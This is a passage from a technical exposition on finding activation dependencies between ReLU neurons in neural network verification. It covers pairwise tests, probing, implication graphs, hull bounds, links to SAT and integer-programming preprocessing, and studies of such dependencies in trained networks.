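The verifier can use the equation z₂ = 0 to eliminate an input. Substituting x₁ = x₂ + 1.5 gives z₁ = 2x₂. If x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], the upper bound is 2, which is worse than before. This bound is too high because it allows values such as x₂ = 1, which would require x₁ = 2.5, outside the box. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ is at most −0.5 wherever z₂ = 0. Applying this limit lowers the upper bound on z₁ to −1, and the test succeeds. Eliminating x₂ instead gives z₁ = 2x₁ − 3, which is at most −1 without tightening the range of x₁.

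*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for such clipping. The formula finds the new limit on one input by setting every other input to the end of its range that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solving for the remaining input. In the example, z₂ ≥ 0 shrinks the box to x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−1, −0.5]. This is the smallest box that contains every permitted input, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

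Clipping becomes weaker as the number of inputs grows, because each input can compensate for the others. Take four inputs in [−1, 1] and the pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.5 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − 2.5.

These neurons are never both active either, since z₁ + z₂ = 2(x₁ + x₂) − 5 is at most −1. But requiring z₂ ≥ 0 only raises the lower limits of x₁ and x₂ to −0.5 and lowers the upper limits of x₃ and x₄ to 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the clipped box still gives z₁ an upper bound of 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2.5 = 0.5.

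### An exact test for first-layer pairs

A linear program can determine whether neurons 1 and 2 are ever both active in the box, by maximising z₁ over the box subject to z₂ ≥ 0. If neuron 2 can be active at all, the two are never both active exactly when this maximum is zero or less. The other three combinations of active and inactive states need the same program with some signs reversed.

Zhou and colleagues show that a program of this form, with one linear constraint and a box, does not need a general solver. For any β ≥ 0, the maximum of z₁ + βz₂ over the whole box is an upper bound on z₁ wherever z₂ ≥ 0, because βz₂ is not negative there. In the two-input example, the bound is

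(1 + β) + |1 − β| − 1.5(1 + β).

The bound is 0.5 at β = 0, falls to −1 at β = 1 and then rises. By linear programming duality, the lowest such bound equals the true maximum. The best β is either zero or a value at which the coefficient of some input is zero, so there are at most n + 1 candidates for n inputs. Sorting them takes O(n log n) time. At β = 1 the coefficient of x₂ is zero, which is why eliminating x₂ gave the exact bound above and eliminating x₁ did not.

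The multiplier is also a certificate, like the ones for unrestricted inputs. Without a region, the weighted sum of the weight vectors had to be zero. Within a box, the weighted sum of the pre-activations may still depend on the input, as z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 3 depends on x₁, provided that it is at most zero throughout the box.

For larger combinations of first-layer states, Drammis and colleagues use a general linear program, like the one for unrestricted inputs but with the region's limits added.

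### Boundaries that touch or coincide

Lemma 1 uses strict inequalities, so it misses a dependency if the boundaries touch. In the two-input example with δ = 1.5, the boundaries meet at (1.5, 0), on the edge of the box. The sum z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ − 3 is still at most zero, so the neurons are never both active. But both pre-activations are zero at the meeting point, so neither upper bound is below zero.

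The same happens if two neurons have pre-activations t and −t for some linear function t of the inputs. They are never both active, but each is zero wherever the other is. Replacing "below zero" with "at most zero" would make the test unsound, because two identical neurons with pre-activation t also give bounds of exactly zero, yet both are active whenever t is positive. The linear program distinguishes the two cases because the maximum of t is zero subject to −t ≥ 0 but positive subject to t ≥ 0.

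### Pairs in a later layer

Lemma 1 also applies to later layers, with the previous layer's outputs h in place of the inputs. The computed bounds on h form a box, and pre-activations are linear in h, so the straight-line proof still works. But the box contains values of h that the network never produces, so even exact bounds over the box can miss dependencies.

In the second layer added to the small network earlier, for example, z₃ = h₁ − 1 and z₄ = h₂ − 1, and neuron 4 is active whenever neuron 3 is. With both inputs in [−1, 1], the box is [0, 1.5] for h₁ and [0, 2.5] for h₂. Within this box, setting z₄ = 0 fixes h₂ at 1 but leaves h₁ free, so z₃ can be as high as 0.5. The test needs a negative upper bound on z₃, so it misses the dependency.

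### Testing a neuron against the next layer

For neurons in consecutive layers, Botoeva and colleagues use a simpler calculation, their Lemma 3. Let i be an unstable neuron, j an unstable neuron in the next layer and w the weight from i to j. The output hᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ. If w is positive, interval arithmetic includes the term w·uᵢ in the upper bound uⱼ. When i is inactive, hᵢ is zero and the verifier can subtract that term. If w is negative, the same term is part of the lower bound lⱼ. This gives two tests:

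- i inactive ⇒ j inactive, if uⱼ − w·uᵢ ≤ 0
- i inactive ⇒ j active, if lⱼ − w·uᵢ ≥ 0

If w has the wrong sign for a test, the subtraction moves the bound further from zero and the test fails.

Lemma 3 is sharper than the sign conditions that Serra and Ramalingam derived from the weights and biases alone. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and two inputs with positive weights, which can contribute at most 0.8 and 0.9. The sign condition shows that at least one input must be active for the neuron to be active, while Lemma 3 shows that both must be, because the neuron's upper bound is 0.7 and subtracting either contribution makes it negative.

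The subtraction is valid only if uⱼ is the interval sum that contains w·uᵢ. Suppose t lies in [−1, 1] and a second-layer neuron adds max(0, t) and max(0, −t) and subtracts 0.5. Its pre-activation is |t| − 0.5, which never exceeds 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5. Subtracting 1 from the tighter bound gives −0.5, which wrongly implies that the neuron is inactive whenever the max(0, t) neuron is. At t = −1, the max(0, t) neuron is inactive, but |t| − 0.5 is 0.5. Botoeva and colleagues point out that tighter bounds from symbolic methods help to reveal dependencies. An implementation that uses these bounds should recompute uⱼ with hᵢ set to zero instead of subtracting w·uᵢ from the tighter bound.

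### What the tests cost

Botoeva and colleagues give the complexity of the analysis as O(k·s²) for k layers of at most s neurons, which is the order of the number of pairs within layers and between neighbouring layers. Their digit classifier has two hidden layers of 512 neurons, so there are at most 523,776 pairs, and fewer once the verifier removes the stable neurons.

This figure excludes the work done for each pair. Once the bounds are known, Lemma 3 takes only a few operations, but Lemma 1 needs new bounds for each pair, and computing them with interval arithmetic means going through all the neurons' inputs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio allow O(s²) for identifying each dependency, which brings the total to O(k·s⁴).

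Botoeva and colleagues repeat the analysis during branch and bound. They argue that when most neurons are still unstable, fixing one rarely fixes another. After several splits, the bounds are tighter and more pairs pass the tests, but a dependency that relies on those splits holds only in that branch of the search.

### Three unstable neurons with two patterns

An example from the same paper shows what the tests find and miss. The network has inputs x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Let t = x₁ − x₂, which ranges over [−1, 2]. The first layer has two neurons, here called P and N, with pre-activations t and −t, so their outputs h_P and h_N are the positive and negative parts of t. In the second layer, neuron D computes the difference h_P − h_N and neuron S computes the sum h_P + h_N.

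Interval arithmetic gives S the range [0, 3], so S is stable. The other three neurons are unstable, with ranges [−1, 2] for P, [−2, 1] for N and [−1, 2] for D. That leaves 2³ = 8 nominal patterns. But h_P − h_N is simply t, so only two patterns occur:

- If t is positive, P and D are active and N is inactive.
- If t is negative, N is active and P and D are inactive.

(At t = 0 all three neurons count as inactive, but this pattern occurs only on the boundary, so a verifier can skip it.)

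Botoeva and colleagues derive from the example that D must be active when N is inactive. With h_N = 0, D's range becomes [0, 2], and they count a lower bound of zero as active. The caption of their diagram lists D as inactive, which contradicts this calculation. Lemma 3 gives the same result as the calculation, since D's lower bound is −1, the weight is −1 and N's upper bound is 1, so the test value is −1 + 1 = 0. The lemma also detects that D must be inactive when P is inactive, because 2 − 2 = 0.

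These two dependencies remove four of the eight patterns. Of the remaining four, two occur, and the other two have P and N both active, with D in either state. Lemma 1 should exclude those two, but P and N have the same boundary, so the lemma's strict inequalities fail. The linear program proves that P and N are never both active, and adding that fact leaves only the two patterns that occur.

### Active neurons can fix later ones too

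Lemma 3 also states that an active neuron never fixes a neuron in the next layer. This is true of the interval calculation. P's output is between 0 and 2 whether P is unstable or active, so learning that P is active does not change D's bounds.

It is false of the network. If P is active, t is positive and D is active. If N is active, t is negative and D is inactive. Lemma 3 does not detect these exact dependencies because the interval calculation ignores the fact that P and N share their inputs, so it still allows N to have a positive output when P is active.

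In this case a verifier could recover them by chaining. P active forces N inactive, by the linear program, and N inactive forces D active, by Lemma 3. But chaining does not always work. Let x lie in [−2, 2], and let two first-layer neurons have pre-activations x and x + 1. The pre-activation of a second-layer neuron is 0.1 times the first neuron's output, plus the second neuron's output, minus 0.9. If the first neuron is active, x is positive, so the second neuron's output exceeds 1 and the second-layer neuron is active. The only intermediate state available for a chain is "the second neuron is active", which is not enough because the implication depends on the size of that neuron's output. At x = −0.5, for instance, the second neuron is active with an output of 0.5, but the second-layer neuron's pre-activation is −0.4.

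Davis and Wu place no such restriction on active neurons. They define an implication as a pair of states that cannot occur together, whichever layers the neurons are in. They test the consequences of each state of every unstable neuron, and prove that each implication they record is true, but do not claim to find them all.

### Dependencies that skip a layer

Botoeva and colleagues test only pairs in the same layer or in consecutive layers. They justify this with Lemma 2, according to which any pattern that satisfies all consecutive-layer dependencies also satisfies every dependency between layers further apart. If that were true, testing distant pairs would be unnecessary.

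A small network is a counterexample. Here t ranges over [−2, 2], and P and N again output max(0, t) and max(0, −t). The second layer has one neuron M with pre-activation h_P − h_N + 5, and the third layer has one neuron F with pre-activation h_M − 5. Since h_P − h_N = t, M's pre-activation is t + 5, which lies between 3 and 7. M is therefore always active and outputs t + 5, so F's pre-activation is t. If P is inactive, t is at most zero, so F is inactive too.

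This is an exact dependency between layers one and three, but it cannot be derived by chaining dependencies between consecutive layers. M has only one state in this region, which gives no information about t. A pattern with P inactive and F active satisfies every consecutive-layer dependency, yet no input produces it.

The problem also arises when M is unstable. If both fives become ones, M's pre-activation is t + 1, which ranges from −1 to 3. P being inactive still forces F to be inactive, because h_M is at most 1 when t ≤ 0. No input therefore makes P inactive and N, M and F active, but this pattern satisfies every exact dependency within the first layer and between consecutive layers. This is because P is inactive while N and M are active at t = −0.5, and M and F are both active at t = 1.

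The verifier remains sound despite the error in Lemma 2. Botoeva and colleagues turn each detected dependency into a dependency cut, a linear inequality for the solver, so missing a dependency only omits a cut. Because some cuts are missing, the search may have to examine patterns that an exact analysis would have excluded.

In both versions of the network, a verifier can find the missing dependency by setting h_P to zero and recomputing the bounds through two layers instead of one. F's upper bound then falls from 2 to 0 in both versions, while M's falls from 7 to 5 in the version with fives and from 3 to 1 in the version with ones.

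## How can a verifier find dependencies by fixing one neuron and propagating the consequences?

The tests in the previous section start from a pair of neurons and check whether one of its four combinations of states is impossible. A verifier can also start from a single neuron, assume that it is active or inactive, and compute which other neurons this fixes. Such a trial is a probe. Davis and Wu probe every unstable neuron in both states before the search begins. For each neuron and each state, the verifier does the following:

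1. It adds the state as a constraint and recomputes the bounds of the other neurons.
2. If the new bounds contradict each other, the state is impossible, and the verifier records the opposite state as a unit lemma, a fact that holds without any assumption.
3. Otherwise, it looks at every other unstable neuron. If the new bounds leave such a neuron only one state, the verifier records an implication from the assumed state to that one.

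Fixing each of n unstable neurons as active and then as inactive takes 2n probes. The digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested had about 121 unstable neurons per region, which means 242 probes, compared with 7,260 pairs to check. A probe can also find dependencies between neurons several layers apart, which Botoeva and colleagues' pairwise tests don't look for.

Each probe must take little computation. Davis and Wu added probing to two verifiers, Marabou, which runs on CPUs, and α-β-CROWN, which uses GPUs. In Marabou, a probe consists of one pass of DeepPoly, a method that bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier ones, and a linear-programming check for contradictions that stops after 400 steps. In α-β-CROWN, a probe is one pass of a related method, α-CROWN.

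### A probe step by step

In the earlier example of two neurons that are never both active, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. If the verifier fixes neuron 1 as active, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, and clipping the box raises the lower limit of both inputs to 0.5. In this smaller box, z₂ is at most 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so neuron 2 is inactive and the verifier records "1 active ⇒ 2 inactive".

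Fixing neuron 1 as inactive gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. This cuts off one corner of the box but doesn't shrink the range of either input, so neuron 2 stays unstable and the verifier records no dependency.

For soundness, the bounds computed in a probe need only contain the true values for every input that satisfies the assumption. If those bounds put z₂ below zero, no input in the region makes both neurons active. Loose bounds cause the verifier to miss implications but not to infer false ones.

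An implication is an exact dependency if the verifier derives it from the region alone. Some verifiers also use the forbidden-output condition to tighten bounds, as *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* does with linear programs. Implications derived that way hold for every counterexample but perhaps not for every input. They are still safe to use in the current query because the verifier is searching only for counterexamples.

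### What a forward pass misses

The network with outputs max(0, t) and max(0, −t) shows how much the dependencies a verifier finds can vary with the way it computes bounds. Let t be the input itself, with range [−1, 2]. P, N and D again have pre-activations t, −t and h_P − h_N, and a new second-layer neuron E has pre-activation h_P + h_N − 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives E the range [−2.5, 0.5], so the verifier treats E as unstable. E is actually always inactive, because its true pre-activation is |t| − 2.5, which never exceeds −0.5.

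A forward-only probe changes the output of the fixed neuron and recomputes the layers after it. A stronger probe also works backward to the range of t and then recomputes everything. (As before, a bound of exactly zero counts as fixing the state.)

| State fixed | Forward only | Also tightening t |
|---|---|---|
| P active | nothing | N inactive, D active, E inactive |
| P inactive | D inactive, E inactive | N active, D inactive, E inactive |
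| N active | nothing | P inactive, D inactive, E inactive |
| N inactive | D active, E inactive | P active, D active, E inactive |
| E active | nothing | impossible |

The last row yields a unit lemma. If E is active, then h_P + h_N ≥ 2.5. Since h_N is at most 1, h_P is at least 1.5, so t ≥ 1.5. Similarly, h_P is at most 2, so h_N is at least 0.5, which requires t ≤ −0.5. No t satisfies both conditions, so E is always inactive.

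A forward-only probe cannot directly relate two neurons in the same layer, because neither feeds the other. It would also have missed the pair in the box above.

Tightening the input ranges isn't always enough either. In Botoeva and colleagues' original version of the network, t is x₁ − x₂, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Fixing P as active requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, but each input can still take any value in its range. To conclude that N is inactive, the verifier has to keep that inequality, for example as a constraint in a linear program.

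### The implication graph

Davis and Wu store the results in a directed graph with two nodes per unstable neuron, one for each state, and an edge for each implication. A unit lemma becomes an edge from the impossible state to its opposite. The graph also has an edge for each contrapositive, which can lead from a later layer to an earlier one. For example, "P inactive ⇒ D inactive" in the forward-only column gives "D active ⇒ P active", which no forward-only probe of D could find.

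Chains of edges give further implications. The forward-only probes show that D is inactive if P is, and the contrapositive of "N inactive ⇒ D active" shows that N is active if D is inactive, so P and N are never both inactive. The verifier can't learn from these chains that P and N are never both active. It needs the backward step for that.

The graph can also show that a state is impossible. Suppose the verifier has the forward-only results, and a separate linear program shows that P and N are never both active. The contrapositives of the forward-only edges imply that if E is active, then P and N are both active. E is therefore always inactive, which the verifier can prove without computing another bound.

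If edges lead from one state to another and back, the two states always occur together. A largest possible group of such states is a strongly connected component, and standard algorithms find all of these components in time proportional to the size of the graph. With the stronger probes and their contrapositives, "P active", "N inactive" and "D active" form one component, so P and D are always in the same state and N is in the opposite one. The three opposite states form another component, an instance of the symmetry that *SAT Solving Using XOR-OR-AND Normal Forms* (2023) uses for logical formulas.

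*On QBF Proofs and Preprocessing* (2013) describes how a solver for logical formulas can replace a component with one representative. A verifier could similarly use a single binary variable for P, N and D. If a component contains both a state and its opposite, the constraints have no solution. This proves the property if the verifier's probes included the forbidden-output condition.

During the search, Davis and Wu's verifier treats the graph as a set of clauses and uses a SAT solver to check whether the states fixed so far are consistent with those clauses. If they are inconsistent, the verifier discards the subproblem before computing any bounds. Otherwise, it fixes any additional states that the solver derives.

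If the graph is consistent, following its edges from the fixed states is enough to find any contradiction. If none appears, both states in each remaining clause are undecided, and an assignment that satisfies the whole graph also satisfies these clauses. The SAT solver can find further contradictions once the verifier adds longer clauses learned during the search.

Following implications in the graph cannot replace probing, because the graph records neurons' activation states but not the sizes of their outputs. In the earlier example with x in [−2, 2], first-layer neurons with pre-activations x and x + 1 fed a later neuron whose pre-activation was 0.1 times the first output, plus the second output, minus 0.9. No chain of implications showed that the later neuron is active whenever the first one is, but a probe does. Fixing the first neuron as active gives x ≥ 0, so the second output is at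 least 1 and the later pre-activation is at least 0.1.

### Bounds that hold in both cases

The two probes of a neuron also give numerical bounds that hold for the whole region. In the example, let S = h_P + h_N. Interval arithmetic gives S the range [0, 3]. With P active, t is in [0, 2] and h_N is zero, so S is in [0, 2]. With P inactive, S is in [0, 1]. Every input makes P either active or inactive, so S is always in [0, 2]. This range runs from the smaller of the two lower bounds to the larger of the two upper bounds, and Davis and Wu call it the hull of the two results.

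E's pre-activation is S − 2.5, so its upper bound falls to −0.5, which again proves that E is inactive. Even when a hull bound doesn't fix any state, it can narrow a neuron's range and so shrink the triangle in its relaxation. Zhou and colleagues point out that each neuron that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of activation patterns.

When the verifier combines the two probes in a pair, it must keep the looser bound at each end. Keeping the tighter upper bound for S would give 1, which is wrong because S is 2 at t = 2. Each pair's hull holds unconditionally, so the verifier can keep the tightest hull from different pairs.

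### Lookahead branching and bounds that loosen

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, by Davis, Wu and others, had already used hull bounds, but it mainly uses trial splits to choose the next neuron to split. The verifier selects a few promising candidates, 10 in Marabou and 15 in α-β-CROWN, and simulates two levels of splits for each. In Marabou, a split that fixes *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other scores *ab* / (*a* + *b* + 1). A split that fixes nine and one scores about 0.8, while one that fixes five and five scores about 2.3, so the formula favours balanced splits. Because the simulations take a lot of computation, the verifier uses them only near the top of the search and then switches to a faster rule.

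This method keeps the bounds common to both halves and discards implications that hold in only one. The paper suggests studying dependencies between neurons in future work, and Davis and Wu do so with their implication graph.

The paper uses hull bounds to fix neurons in Marabou but not in α-β-CROWN. It warns that with CROWN and α-CROWN, tightening one neuron's bounds can loosen the bounds on later neurons, and it calls fixing neuron states from these bounds unsound.

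The loosening does occur. CROWN and DeepPoly replace each unstable ReLU with one line above its graph and one below. Both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z are valid lower lines. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), DeepPoly uses h ≥ z if |u| > |l| and h ≥ 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the upper and lower lines. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes CROWN's switch between the same two lower lines as a source of discontinuity.

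For example, suppose z is in [−2, 1.9] and a later neuron has pre-activation h + 1. The rule selects h ≥ 0, so the later neuron has a lower bound of 1 and is stably active. If the verifier then tightens z's range to [−1.8, 1.9], the rule selects h ≥ z. The later neuron's lower bound drops to −0.8, so the neuron appears unstable.

But the new bound is still valid, since the later pre-activation is never below −0.8. A hull of valid bounds is also valid, so any state it fixes is correct. The paper's claim that the hull is never looser than the original bounds is false. A verifier that overwrote its old bounds could therefore lose information, but it would not exclude a real counterexample. It can avoid the loss by keeping the tighter of the old bound and the hull at each end. Leaving state fixing out of α-β-CROWN thus looks more cautious than necessary.

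Davis and Wu run probes in α-β-CROWN, and their proofs assume only that the computed bounds are sound. α-CROWN replaces the fixed rule with a lower line h ≥ αz, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains. α-CROWN normally improves these slopes over repeated passes, but Davis and Wu reuse the slopes from the initial bound computation. These may not be the best slopes for a particular probe, but they are valid, and reusing them avoids the repeated passes.

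Bounds can still loosen when reused slopes keep the relaxation from jumping between 0 and 1. When a probe fixes a neuron as active, the relaxation becomes h = z. If the pass then computes the lowest value of z from the original input box, it can get a negative lower bound on h, where h ≥ 0 gave zero. Keeping the old bounds as well prevents this.

### Probing again during the search

Repeating probes deeper in the search can prove more, but as with Botoeva and colleagues' repeated analysis, the results may hold only in one branch. For example, the three neurons with pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ − 1 are never all active, but no two of them have a dependency when both inputs lie in [−3, 3]. If the search splits on neuron 1 and fixes it as active, then x₁ ≥ 0. Probing neuron 2 as active in that branch gives x₂ ≥ 0, so the third pre-activation is at most −1 and neuron 3 must be inactive.

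The implication "2 active ⇒ 3 inactive" holds in this branch but not in the other, where the input (−3, 1) makes neurons 2 and 3 both active. If the verifier stored the implication globally, it would wrongly exclude that input, which might be a counterexample. It could safely store the clause "at least one of neurons 1, 2 and 3 is inactive", which includes the split on neuron 1.

Davis and Wu avoid the problem by re-probing only when no split is in force and the verifier has proved new unit lemmas since the last round. The verifier can derive such lemmas during the search, for instance by shortening a learned clause to a single state. Every fixed state then holds for the whole query, so every new implication does too. Under this rule, re-probing happens only at the root, with more neurons fixed than before, even though Davis and Wu motivate it with the tighter bounds deep in the search. A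 full round takes about as long as the first one, so running one at every subproblem would take up most of the search time.

### Origins in SAT solving and integer programming

SAT solvers have long used the same method on logical formulas. Their basic inference step is unit propagation, which infers that one statement in a clause is true when all the others are false. Järvisalo and Korhonen, in *Conditional Lower Bounds for Failed Literals and Related Techniques*, call an assumption about one variable a failed literal if unit propagation derives a contradiction from it. The solver can then add its opposite as a fact, which corresponds to a unit lemma.

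Testing every assumption once takes time roughly quadratic in the size of the formula. Järvisalo and Korhonen show that a substantially faster method would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow SAT solving must be in the worst case. Their proof applies to logical formulas and doesn't establish a lower bound for probing networks.

*Probing-Based Preprocessing Techniques for Propositional Satisfiability* (Lynce and Marques-Silva, 2003) puts the results of all probes into a table with one row for each assumption. If the two rows for a variable share a consequence, that consequence always holds. The paper attributes this rule, which is the logical counterpart of the hull bound, to the earlier Stålmarck's method. The program also merges equivalent variables, but it does not add the other implications as clauses, because many new clauses can slow a solver.

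Integer-programming solvers fix a binary variable and propagate the consequences through linear inequalities. *Preprocessing and Probing Techniques for Mixed Integer Programming Problems* covers fixing binary variables and possible ways to use the logical consequences.

The big-M encoding has a binary variable for each unstable neuron, so a general solver can also probe a network. For the two neurons in the box, setting a₁ = 1 gives z₁ ≥ 0, and tightening the input bounds then gives z₂ ≤ −1, as before. Since l₂ = −3.5, the encoding requires h₂ ≤ z₂ + 3.5(1 − a₂). Because h₂ is also at least 0, a₂ is at most about 0.71, and since it is binary, it must be 0.

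A verifier can find the rule that three neurons are never all active by fixing two of them as active, because the bounds then force the third to be inactive. Probing one neuron at a time cannot find this rule directly. *Serial and Parallel Two-Column Probing for Mixed-Integer Programming* (Dai and Chen, 2024) uses this approach for general integer programs and tries all four combinations of values for each selected pair of variables. It also combines the bounds from the four cases and keeps any old bounds that are tighter.

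Probing pairs of variables can also tighten the bounds implied by fixing just one. In one of their examples, w, x, y and z are binary variables and t lies in [−3, 3], with constraints t + x + y + z ≥ 1, w + y ≤ 1 and w ≥ z. Setting x = 1 and propagating shows only that t ≥ −2, because propagation still allows y and z to both be 1. Also setting w = 1 forces y = 0, while setting w = 0 forces z = 0. In both cases t ≥ −1, so x = 1 alone implies t ≥ −1.

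Probing every pair of 121 unstable neurons would take 29,040 probes, compared with 242 for probing each neuron alone. Dai and Chen consider only pairs of variables that appear together in a constraint, rank them by how closely they are connected, and stop after at most 30 seconds. They pass the tighter bounds and the newly found forbidden pairs to the solver, but discard the implication graph because it contains too many implications.

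## How common are dependencies in trained networks, and what do they reveal about them?

With random weights, two first-layer neurons almost never have a dependency over the whole input space. If trained networks have many dependent pairs, the dependencies must come from training or from restricting the inputs to a smaller region. The most direct evidence comes from networks small enough to draw.

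### Boundaries that separate during training

In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) trained three classifiers with two inputs and plotted the boundaries where each neuron changes state. The networks had 3, 6 and 9 hidden layers and between 107 and 1,743 parameters. Each was trained on three sets of labelled points, and in the easiest set a straight line can separate the classes. After training, the neurons' boundaries formed roughly parallel shells that rarely crossed each other. They also tended to lie away from the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Larger networks had more shells, but their decision boundaries looked no more complicated.

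Training must have produced this arrangement, at least in the first layer. All biases started at zero, so every first-layer boundary began as a line through the origin and crossed all the others there. Lines that never cross produce fewer activation patterns, since 20 of them divide the plane into only 21 regions, whereas 20 in general position divide it into 211.

The plots show only nine networks, and Snyder and Vishwanath did not count dependencies. Networks with two inputs are also a favourable case for finding dependencies, because first-layer boundaries often crossed in the image classifiers that Drammis and colleagues studied.

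*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) shows why such studies need untrained networks for comparison. Bleher used classifiers with two inputs and seven or eight hidden neurons. To test whether a group of neurons affects another neuron, Bleher shifted the inputs so that the group's outputs shrank, then checked whether the other neuron's output changed significantly. The test found up to 365 such groups in trained networks, counting different orderings separately, and at most 23 in networks with hand-designed weights. But it found similar numbers in untrained networks as in trained ones. For one architecture, five of 12 untrained results were larger than the trained result for the same class of inputs. These relations concern the size of outputs rather than activation states, but the same control would be useful for studying dependencies.

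### Reading a network as a logical circuit

Snyder and Vishwanath also rewrote each classifier exactly as a combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Because max(0, z) is the larger of 0·z and 1·z, a ReLU with a positive outgoing weight contributes a maximum over two choices, and one with a negative weight contributes a minimum. A maximum is at least zero if some choice is, which gives an "or", and a minimum is at least zero if every choice is, which gives an "and".

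For example, take the small network from earlier, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, but lower label A's constant score to 0.8. Label B scores at least as high as A if h₂ − h₁ − 0.8 ≥ 0. This holds exactly when some a₂ in {0, 1} satisfies

a₂z₂ − a₁z₁ − 0.8 ≥ 0 for both a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1.

The choice a₂ = 0 fails, because a₁ = 0 then gives −0.8. With a₂ = 1, the case a₁ = 0 requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.3, and the case a₁ = 1 gives 0.2, which is always enough. The classifier reduces to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.3.

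Snyder and Vishwanath prove that the circuit needs only the activation patterns that occur at the decision boundary. In this example, only the pattern with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active occurs there, and it gives the same inequality directly. On the middle dataset, their largest network had 622 patterns, but only six occurred at the decision boundary, so the classifier became an "or" of six linear inequalities.

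They found the patterns by evaluating the network on a grid of inputs. This method can miss small regions, and they describe computing the patterns from the weights as an open problem. For handwritten digits, a grid over the 784-pixel images would be too large to evaluate, so they inserted a linear layer of four to six neurons before the first hidden layer and searched over its outputs. The networks learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and their circuits nearly always contained parts that recognised individual digits.

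One of these networks had memorised its 1,000 training images and reached only 78 percent accuracy on new ones. Its circuit had a part for excluding fours. The network misclassified none of the training fours but 45 percent of the test fours. Replacing that part with a separately trained network cut the error rate on fours to 9 percent and raised overall accuracy to 83 percent.

These circuits are exact for the patterns found, but they give little evidence of how common dependencies are in ordinary digit classifiers. The narrow layer leaves the rest of the network with at most six inputs, which by itself rules out most patterns. The circuits also differed in almost all 21 runs, and Snyder and Vishwanath chose which to show mainly by whether they fit on a page.

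### Boundaries that do not cross but leave every combination possible

Snyder and Vishwanath infer from the parallel shells that the neurons' states depend on one another. More generally, they state that if the boundaries of k neurons share no point, some of the 2ᵏ combinations of states cannot occur.

If k first-layer neurons take every combination of positive and negative pre-activations in a convex region, their k boundaries all meet at some input in that region. The k pre-activations at each input form a point z in k-dimensional space. These points form a convex set because the region is convex and the pre-activations are linear. If the set did not contain the origin, some nonzero vector v would satisfy v·z ≥ 0 for every z in it. But since every sign combination occurs, some z has each zᵢ opposite in sign to vᵢ wherever vᵢ is nonzero, which makes v·z negative. The set therefore contains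 the origin, so all k pre-activations are zero at some input.

In deeper layers, the inference can fail. Let x lie in [0, 4], and let the first layer output h₁ = max(0, x − 2) and h₂ = max(0, 2 − x). Two second-layer neurons have pre-activations

z_p = 1 − h₁ − h₂ = 1 − |x − 2| and z_q = h₁ − h₂ = x − 2.

Neuron p changes state at 1 and 3, and neuron q changes state at 2. Their boundaries have no point in common, yet all four combinations occur:

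| x | Neuron p | Neuron q |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | inactive | inactive |
| between 1 and 2 | active | inactive |
| between 2 and 3 | active | active |
| between 3 and 4 | inactive | active |

If the network had a second input with no effect, the boundaries would be three parallel lines, much like the shells in the plots. The plots alone therefore do not establish a dependency.

The inference is safe for two neurons if one neuron's boundary is connected and the other neuron's active and inactive sets are each connected. The first neuron's boundary then lies within one of those two sets, so that neuron keeps the same state throughout the other set. In the example, p's boundary has two pieces, one on each side of q's boundary.

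For deeper layers, Snyder and Vishwanath also give a sound algebraic test that extends the earlier comparison of two neurons' weights to larger groups. For example, if four neurons have no biases and w₁ + w₂ − w₃ − w₄ has no negative component, then z₁ + z₂ ≥ z₃ + z₄ for all nonnegative inputs from the previous layer. Neurons 1 and 2 therefore cannot both have negative pre-activations while 3 and 4 are active.

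### Implications mined from data

For larger networks, researchers have looked for implications in recorded activations. In *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, Hu and Tian (2022) reduce each neuron's output to true or false and draw an edge where one neuron's state approximately implies another's on the training data. For example, in a network that distinguishes even from odd digits, neuron 31 is usually active when neuron 28 is. They report that the implications also hold with high accuracy on test data in image, text and code models, including transformers.

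However, an implication can be highly accurate even when the two neurons are unrelated. If neuron j is active on 99 percent of inputs, "i active ⇒ j active" will hold about 99 percent of the time for an unrelated neuron i. The implication is informative only if its accuracy exceeds j's base rate.

Hu and Tian also found implications between neurons in two separately trained models. Neither model feeds into the other, so the weights of one model cannot explain these implications. More likely, both models learned to respond to the same features of the inputs.

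They report that approximate implications between pairs of states generalise only after training, and that in trained models these implications persist on random inputs. This does not hold for all relations between states, since even an untrained first layer has many forbidden combinations of several states if it has few inputs.

Hu and Tian's causal claim is that the graph predicts how the network responds when someone changes its activations. They test this with the theory from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which matches parts of a network to variables in a simpler causal model. An experimenter then gives one part the value it takes on a different input and checks whether the output changes as the model predicts. To make a digit classifier answer "2", Hu and Tian look for neurons whose activation is sufficient for that answer, then activate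 the neurons that those require. These interventions changed the network's answers.

This is evidence that those neurons influence the output, but a dependency between two neurons can exist without a causal link between them. In the small network, neuron 2 is active whenever neuron 1 is. Both are in the first layer, so forcing neuron 1 to be active at the input (−1, 0) leaves neuron 2 inactive, a combination that no input can produce. Bleher avoids such combinations by changing the input instead of setting activations. Only combinations that inputs can produce matter for verification.

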